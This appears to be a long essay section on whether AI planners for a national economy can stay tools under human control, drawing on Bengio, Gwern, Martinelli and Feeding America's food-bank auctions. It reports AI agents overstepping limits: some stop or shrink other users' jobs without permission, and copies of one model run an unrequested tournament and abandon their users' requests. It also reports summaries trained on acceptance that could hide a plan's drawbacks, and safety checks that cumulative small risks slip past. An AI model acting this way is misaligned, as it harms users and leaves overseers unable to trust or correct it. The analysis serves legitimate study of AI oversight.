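| Issuing the plan | A minister | A safety check and a list of the largest changes |

In the heater example, the software reports that its forecasts for mountain villages are poor and that a pilot would help. The council approves a trial in three villages that volunteered, local staff run it, and the statistics office enters the results. The optimizer then combines the new forecasts with parliament's formula.

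The objective is in the optimizer, where anyone can read it, and isn't used to train the predictor. This removes one reason for biased forecasts. But the optimizer still searches the forecasts for the plan with the highest score, and it will pick plans that score well by influencing people if the objective rewards that.

### Asking for the plan people will like best

Suppose officials ask for the plan that will get the highest approval in a December survey, and the predictor gives these forecasts:

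| Plan | Forecast approval | Forecast without publicity or bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Warm homes | 62% | 62% |
| Warm homes and a publicity campaign | 70% | 62% |
| Colder homes, the campaign and a bonus just before the survey | 74% | 51% |

The optimizer returns the plan with colder homes because the officials asked for the plan that gets the most approval. Every forecast may be honest, and no part of the software has a hidden goal. But if the officials carry out the plan without examining it further, the planner as a whole is steering the economy.

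The last column shows the main benefit of a disinterested predictor. Its designers want it to answer questions about interventions, so officials can ask what approval would be without the campaign and the bonus. A system trained to win approval might learn to hide how much difference these make, which an honest predictor has no incentive to do. But somebody still has to ask, and the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the system can predict people's reactions to untried plans.

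The same problem can arise between the software and the minister. Gwern cites a warning from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, that a tool's summary might leave out an important drawback or present a plan in the most attractive light. If engineers improve the summaries by training the software on which plans ministers accepted, it will learn to write summaries that get plans accepted. This training would break the rule of consequence-invariance, even though it might look like ordinary product improvement.

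### When the forecast changes the result

Advice also has effects that nobody intends. Gwern's example is Waze, which only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow its suggestions that they change the traffic it is planning for. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of a forecast as an action with effects. Before releasing a forecast $q$, the scaffold checks that the predictor would still give $q$ once everybody has seen it.

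More than one forecast can pass this check. Suppose people want a telephone only if they expect others to have one, so that 10 percent of households get one if the planner forecasts less than 40 percent, and 80 percent do if it forecasts 40 percent or more. Forecasts of 10 and 80 percent would both come true, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which could, for example, release the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

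In an economy, choosing which forecast to release would be a major decision, even though it would look like a technical one. Releasing the higher forecast gives the country a telephone network. In the cycling example, every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 passes, so the rule for choosing among them determines how many people cycle. Parliament should probably set that rule along with the objective.

### Is the whole planner an agent anyway?

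Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even though the predictor isn't. A system that plans an economy would almost certainly be an agent, however its work is divided, just as a planning ministry without computers is one.

The objection is therefore correct, but the separation is still useful. The divided planner's goal is a published formula that parliament can change without retraining anything, and nothing in the predictor's training would reward it for resisting the change. If a single system had instead learned to plan by trial and error, its goal might be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

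The predictor is safe if its forecasts don't lean toward particular outcomes, but the planner is safe only if the objective is also adequate, people can stop the plan, and many small decisions don't add up to a large harm. The safety check can miss this accumulation because it judges one answer at a time. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the scaffold releases the answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the release if that would raise the odds too much. Suppose each release raises the odds of a nationwide heating failure by only 1 percent, which the check allows. If the effects compound, 1,000 releases multiply the odds by about 21,000, and a risk of one in a million becomes a risk of about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check the total risk separately or assume that it is acceptable.

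They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice. For a planner that supplies fuel, issuing no plan on Monday could leave homes cold on Tuesday. The planner would need a fallback, such as repeating the previous day's plan, but this gets riskier the longer it continues.

### What does a signature add?

The division of labour relies on a minister who issues the plan, but no minister can read a plan with 10 million entries. At one second per entry, reading it would take one person about 350 eight-hour days. If the planner revises the plan daily and someone must spend a minute on each entry, the ministry needs about 21,000 full-time reviewers.

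Checking a sample reliably catches only common mistakes. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some of them. If only 100 entries are wrong, the sample has about a 1 percent chance of including any, even if those 100 are a whole region's insulin deliveries. Some of the worst errors can't be seen in any single entry, such as an order for batteries in a plan that contains no lamps.

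People also check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Gwern describes drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking, and signs that work pressure is leading the people who oversee military drones to approve decisions without properly checking them. In chess, people who partnered with programs at first improved the programs' play, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

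Officials could do more good by approving totals and limits. They could check how much heating each region gets, which groups lose the most compared with yesterday, and whether the plan meets every guarantee. A separate team should decide what the summary contains, so that nobody can tailor it to a particular plan. Officials could also approve rules in advance. For example, the software might issue daily changes by itself if no output moves by more than 2 percent, and refer larger changes to a person. This resembles Karnofsky's suggestion of dropping reviews one by one, and it gives the software some power to act. The limits have to cover longer periods too, because an increase of 2 percent a day compounds to 81 percent in 30 days.

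An official's signature on the full plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good, but it establishes who is responsible and preserves the power to refuse. Gosplan insisted that a calculation was not a plan until somebody in authority adopted it, and the same rule could apply to an AI's calculations. The power to refuse is of little use, though, if officials have no other plan ready or nobody remembers how to make one.

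### What would the separation cost?

Leaving the asking and acting to people slows some kinds of planning more than others. A week of debate over an annual plan for housing takes up about 2 percent of the year. An electricity grid has to respond within seconds, so people can only set the rules beforehand. Bread and fuel are in between, and daily changes within approved limits would probably work well enough for them.

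Human approval will account for a growing share of the cost of planning as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. Suppose a daily plan takes 1 million dollars of computing and 100,000 dollars of officials' time to approve, so that approval is about 9 percent of the total. After five years at that rate, the computing costs about 1,000 dollars and approval is about 99 percent of the total. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too.

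Keeping the asking and acting outside the optimizer also limits what a ministry can buy. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Bengio and colleagues want to train their predictor from scratch. They argue that it would lose no predictive power, but as of July 2026 they had not shown this in practice. A ministry that wanted a planner now would have to adapt commercial models, and the theorem wouldn't apply to those. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts a similar short-term compromise, adapting existing models to check other systems' outputs, and acknowledges that this gives weaker assurance.

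Gwern's argument from competition is weaker inside a planned economy. A trading firm that requires human approval loses business to faster firms, but a sole planner has no domestic rival. A government could forbid its software to issue orders and accept a somewhat slower economy. It would still face competition from other countries, and its own officials would have reasons to let the software issue orders. If they approved every daily plan unchanged for a year, the approval step would seem only to cause delay, and it would be hard to show that it had prevented anything.

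## Can a planner leave discovery to other people and machines?

A planner could keep its software passive and let other people or machines look for new goods and new uses for old ones. The software would then calculate with whatever they found. But they would need permission to use some of the planner's steel and labour for purposes that aren't in the plan.

### Martinelli's three levels of agency

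Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that no economy can do without such people, however good its computers are. He counts anything that acts by itself toward some end as an agent, even a thermostat, and then distinguishes three levels:

- An *active* agent responds to fixed conditions in a fixed way. A speed camera issues a fine when a car passes too fast.
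- A *reactive* agent works out how to reach a goal it already has. A chess program adapts its moves to its opponent's.
- A *proactive* agent can give itself a new goal. An office worker can abruptly get up and go for a walk by the lake.

He says that in a market, shoppers need only the first level for their economic role, employees and managers need only the second, and entrepreneurs supply the third. His account of entrepreneurs comes mainly from Kirzner, who describes them as noticing a gap between what things cost and what people would value. For example, one entrepreneur decides to sell a device for controlling washing machines remotely, which no household has asked for. Another decides to import copper, and shipping traffic in the Suez Canal starts to matter to them.

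Cosmos Institute retells Kirzner's story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that it's only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never thought of combining them. A planner with complete data could miss useful combinations in the same way.

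Martinelli finds many active and reactive agents in the schemes of Lange and of Cottrell and Cockshott, but nobody who is allowed to pursue a goal outside the plan. He concludes that central planning is impossible in principle. But he sets a very high standard. In a town of 1,000 people, the planner would have to give each person the exact car they would have chosen in a free market. An adequate objective requires much less, and a planner hardly needs an entrepreneur to supply next winter's bread and heating.

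Martinelli also attributes a lack of proactive people to the nature of organisations, when it may only result from their rules. Akio Morita launched the Sony Walkman in 1979, although the company's own research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute uses the case to show that surveys miss wants that a product creates. One famous success is weak evidence of how often such hunches succeed. But Morita was working inside a large company and spending its money, so an organisation can contain proactive people if it lets some of them overrule the research. State managers in Martinelli's account can't do this because they have to comply with the plan. He leaves proposals for decentralised planning to a separate paper, so his argument doesn't rule out a planner that gives its managers more freedom.

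### Can a machine give itself a new goal?

Martinelli thinks AI systems are reactive at best, because their goals always come from their code, their training data or their users. He considers the objection that artificial general intelligence could be proactive, and answers that nobody can foresee such a system and that it's probably impossible in principle.

That answer is less convincing than it used to be. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) mention in *Worse Together* that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. People set the problem, but in such work the agents have to set many intermediate goals themselves. In an experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had conflicting instructions for a shared codebase. They set up a tournament,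 which their users hadn't asked for, to see whose program performed best. The losers then handed the code over to the winner and abandoned their own users' requests. It isn't clear how much of this came from training the model to cooperate.

Martinelli could reply that these were only means to goals that people had set. But he describes entrepreneurs in the same way, as people who keep "creating new proxy goals to make profit". If creating proxy goals makes somebody proactive, then an AI told to make a profit can be proactive too, and if it doesn't, most entrepreneurs aren't proactive either. He might say that the wish for profit is at least the entrepreneur's own, but people get their wishes from biology and upbringing, and a household that wants the washing-machine gadget has no reason to care where the inventor's motives came from.

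None of this shows that a passive planner would be enough. If Martinelli is right that an economy needs proactive agents but wrong that machines can't be such agents, the planner could become one by running software that decides what would be worth making. He rejects a human dictator because no single mind could handle the information, but that objection is much weaker against an AI. Anyone who wants the planner to remain a tool would have to reject this option and leave room for others to make those decisions.

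An optimizer can calculate how much leaving that room lowers its score. In the two-good economy with a weight of 1.9 on B, setting aside 5 percent of the inputs for outside projects takes 6 hours of labour and 5 units of material. At shadow prices of 0.9 and 0.1, this lowers the best score by 5.9 points out of 118. But the optimizer can't estimate the return, because the projects may produce something its formula has no term for. If it only maximised its score, it would set nothing aside. People therefore have to impose the reserve as a constraint and decide who may use it.

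### A warehouse full of potatoes

The best natural experiment on a planner handing over choices comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes its switch from central allocation to bidding in 2005. Prendergast, an economist, helped design the new system, so he isn't a neutral observer.

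Before the change, Feeding America ranked food banks by how much food they had received relative to their need, which it measured roughly by the number of poor people in their area. When a donor offered a truckload, staff called the food bank at the top of the list. The food bank had four to six hours to decide, and it paid for transport. If it said no, staff called the next food bank, but Feeding America still counted the load as received by the first, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared.

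This worked almost perfectly by its own measure. A food bank with 1 percent more need got 1.01 percent more food by weight. But weight was a poor proxy, since a pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of peanut butter. The charity also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. It didn't know which food banks had full refrigerators or generous local donors.

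Under the old system, whether a food bank accepted or refused a load showed little about how much it needed the food. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that food banks were about three times as likely to accept a given load under that system as under the new one. They couldn't tell when a better offer would come, so they took food that another food bank needed more.

Under the new Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with an internal currency called shares. Each food bank's budget depends on its need, so a rich city can't outbid a poor one just by raising more money. Sealed bids close twice a day, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight Feeding America hands the spent shares back out in proportion to need. If bidders spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2 percent of the total need gets 200 of them. Bids can go as low as −2,000 shares, so a food bank can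 earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants, such as fizzy drinks.

The prices showed how much the food banks' needs differed from what the centre had assumed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had more produce than they could use. Over several years, a quarter of food banks chose to take less than half as much food by weight as before, and another quarter took more than twice as much. Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or 115 million dollars a year. Small food banks got 72 percent more food per client than large ones. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, although a before-and-after comparison of one charity can't show how much of the increase the new system caused.

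### What did the bidding add?

Altmann's later study used individual bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate several alternatives. It expresses the benefit of each as the number of tons a day that would be equally valuable under the Choice System:

| Arrangement | Value in tons a day |
|---|---|
| The old queue | 215 |
| A queue in which every food bank can get an offer | 232 |
| Auctions of one load at a time | 270 |
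| The Choice System, with many loads at once | 320 |

Of the 105 tons gained, 38 come from letting food banks show how badly they want a load. The largest part, 50 tons, comes from offering many loads together, so a food bank can see everything available that day before it bids. A central planner could copy some of this. It could easily offer each load to everybody, and it could publish each day's loads in a batch, though Altmann wasn't able to simulate batches without bids.

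The knowledge the centre lacked was also fairly ordinary. Altmann attributes about 93 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in what the food banks had in stock. A food bank can state that it has 40 tons of potatoes, and software could now read its inventory every hour. So the case is strong evidence that a planner's ignorance did harm, but weaker evidence that only bidding could fix it. Relying on food banks to report their stocks would bring back the problem of honesty, since one with plenty of pasta would have a reason to hide some of it. Under the Choice System, it does not have to report its pasta and can just not bid for more.

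The system also adapts to events that nobody has written into an allocation rule. In November 2025 a government shutdown disrupted programmes that usually supply baby formula, and food banks across the country began looking for it. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares that day but lost the formula to a New York food bank, which bid 40,000, more than Missouri's entire balance. This doesn't show that babies in New York needed the formula more, because a high bid may also come from a food bank that has been saving its shares.

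Food banks discovered very little that was new in Kirzner's sense, because they chose among familiar goods that donors had already made. The closest they came to entrepreneurship was selling their own surplus to other food banks for shares, which added about 12 million pounds of food a year.

Still, a planner might allocate most goods by formula and leave a small share that people could use to correct its mistakes. Prendergast's 2016 draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* puts the food allocated by bidding at about a tenth of all the food in the network. Food banks could use that tenth to offset whatever they had too much or too little of, which improved the distribution of the rest.

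### A simulation without newcomers

Nobody can run a whole economy under both a planner and a market, so *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares the two in simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 percent, works out the inputs that every sector needs and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust output to expected profits, and prices rise or fall with excess demand over ten rounds. A second version of the market has smoother prices and more reserves. A separate program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution.

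In five economies held back for the final test, the planner's average loss was 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the improved market. The planner won in every economy, under every weighting of the losses, and in five searches for conditions that would make it lose.

The paper explains why this isn't good evidence for planning. The program assigns firms to sectors at random. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, and no firm can move into them. The planner has a production target for every sector, and the program assumes that it never violates people's rights. The planner also has access to the whole table of techniques, while the market's firms don't buy inputs from one another. The paper concludes that what the two sides face is "not yet a common discovery problem".

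Kirzner's entrepreneur would get rich in an economy where two-fifths of sectors have customers but no supplier. The simulation has no such entrepreneur, and it treats innovation only as a penalty that grows under certain shocks. Despite the paper's title, the simulation doesn't test polycentric planning either. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used "polycentric" for systems with many partly independent centres of decision. In the simulation, the regions only contribute to an average that corrects the planner's estimate. They have no budgets and can't appeal against a target. A useful next version would let firms and regional planners pay to enter an empty sector and lose the money if they guess wrong.

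### When everyone has their own agent

If machines can do some of the discovering, households and firms might each send an AI agent to bid and bargain for them. Paliskara and colleagues tested how well such agents share a limited resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to run their jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. In others, the agents competed for time to merge code before a release, for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, or for what went into a group order or booking. For comparison, a single agent handled everybody's requests. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, the results were:

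| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Separate agents with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% of the best result | 30% | Above the single agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Time to merge code | 92% of the best result | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% of cases solved | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice as many special requests met | About half as many | 73% of failures put right, against 46% on a plain rerun |

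The separate agents in the third column could message each other, and some of their failures look very human. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything on the computing task fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Agents from two other developers stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, and those runs usually scored higher. A planner that looked only at the total would therefore reward agents for overriding people.

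This is limited support for a central planner, because the experiment tests coordination and not discovery. The single agent received every user's request directly, so it never had to find out what people wanted. The separate agents also had no prices or budgets to show whose job mattered most. Food banks compete for scarce truckloads too, but they have a common currency and a fixed closing time. The last column suggests that much of the problem was missing rules. In the clinic, three extra instructions put the separate agents ahead of the single one. Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody can count on such instructions, or on a team leader, in settings that arise on their own.

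### Planning a power grid

Some central planning works well every day, and one example is the dispatch of power stations. Suppose station 1 can supply 400 megawatts at a cost of 20 tokens per megawatt-hour, station 2 can supply 300 at 50, and station 3 can supply 300 at 90. With $g_i$ as the output of station $i$, $c_i$ its cost, $k_i$ its capacity and $D$ the demand, the operator has to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i c_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = D, \quad 0 \le g_i \le k_i.$$

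If demand is 600 megawatts, station 1 runs at full power and station 2 supplies the other 200. This costs 18,000 tokens an hour, and one more megawatt would cost another 50 tokens. Real grids also have limits on power lines and the cost of starting up a station. These make the problem nonlinear in the way that troubled Shalizi, but operators usually solve it accurately enough and in time.

The optimizer needs almost no agency here because other people have already decided its goal. Nearly everyone agrees that the lights should stay on at the lowest safe cost. Megawatts are interchangeable. Meters show how much power people are using, and the operator doesn't need to know whether they are baking or watching television. If supply falls short, instruments show it within seconds. Households do all the discovering when they decide to buy an electric heater or car.

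Even so, the costs used in dispatch (20, 50 and 90 tokens) depend on what coal, gas and labour are worth in the rest of the economy. In a fully planned economy those values would be shadow prices, so dispatch, like any of Drexler's services, would still rely on an objective for the whole economy.

Agreement also ends when there is a shortage. If the operator has to cut off either a smelter or a suburb, it can't choose by minimising cost without a figure for the harm to each. Station owners can also lie about their costs. Stations 1 and 2 can supply only 700 megawatts together, so if demand rises to 750, the owner of station 3 could claim a cost of 300 tokens and the optimizer would still have to use that station. Regulators deal with this by capping offers or checking fuel bills, which works because fuel, unlike a household's tastes, is easy to measure.

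In experiments on some grids, households' devices now trade energy. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, software in these local energy markets takes over decisions from its users, who must trust it without being able to see how it decides.

### Who writes the rules?

Delegation moves agency from the centre to bidders, firms and the software that acts for them, rather than removing it. This can still be an improvement, because none of these agents has the whole economy as its goal, each can spend only what it has, and a mistake by one does limited damage. Cosmos Institute points out that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses their own capital, whereas a society that abolishes its prices puts everyone at risk. A planner that let AI systems compete for its reserve would have to recreate the entrepreneur's risk of loss, perhaps by making each system's owners pay for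 part of its failures.

The centre also keeps a great deal of power. Feeding America no longer decides who gets the cereal, but its formula for need determines how much each food bank can spend. Those budgets work like the weights in Harsanyi's sum, and bidding can't reveal what they should be. The people who eat the food don't bid, so the system depends on how well the food banks judge what those people need.

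Food banks seem to have accepted the rules because their own directors helped write them. Eight directors sat on the design committee with three of the charity's staff and four academics, and the committee met for more than a year. One director, who told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets, later became one of the system's keenest users. Prendergast wanted winners to pay the second-highest bid, which would have made strategy less important, but the committee preferred the clarity of having winners pay what they bid. It also chose sealed bids so that a large food bank with staff to spare couldn't outbid a small one at the last second.

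AI representatives could bring that last problem back. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) warns that differences in people's access to AI agents, and in the agents' capabilities, could widen existing gaps in power and opportunity, though wide access could also narrow them. Two households with equal budgets would not be equal if one had a much better negotiator. Feeding America offered to bid for food banks that found the auctions daunting, but they accepted only while a director was on holiday. A household, however, can't follow auctions for millions of goods, so it would have to delegate most of its choices. Its representative would then need a working definition of what is good for the household, and Cosmos Institute doubts that most people would ever inspect that definition.

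Rules can also become a way of steering outcomes. Feeding America adjusts the supply of shares, its currency, by a simple rule. If the supply of food grows by 5 percent, so does the supply of shares. Anybody can check this, and the rule isn't designed to produce any particular result. Suppose an optimizer instead reset the budgets every night to maximise the percentage of bids that succeed. It could raise that percentage by moving shares from food banks that keep trying for baby formula to those that are content with cheap drinks. It would never order anyone to take anything, and every food bank would still be free to bid.

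The number of separate agents may also be misleading. If one company's model represents ten million households, an update to that model changes ten million bidding strategies on the same day. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* repeats a warning that groups of AI agents could develop dangerous goals that none of their members has. The agents that settled their conflict with a tournament did something milder, but the losing users still did not get what they had asked for. A planner that relied on such representatives would record a peaceful agreement and might never learn what those users had wanted.
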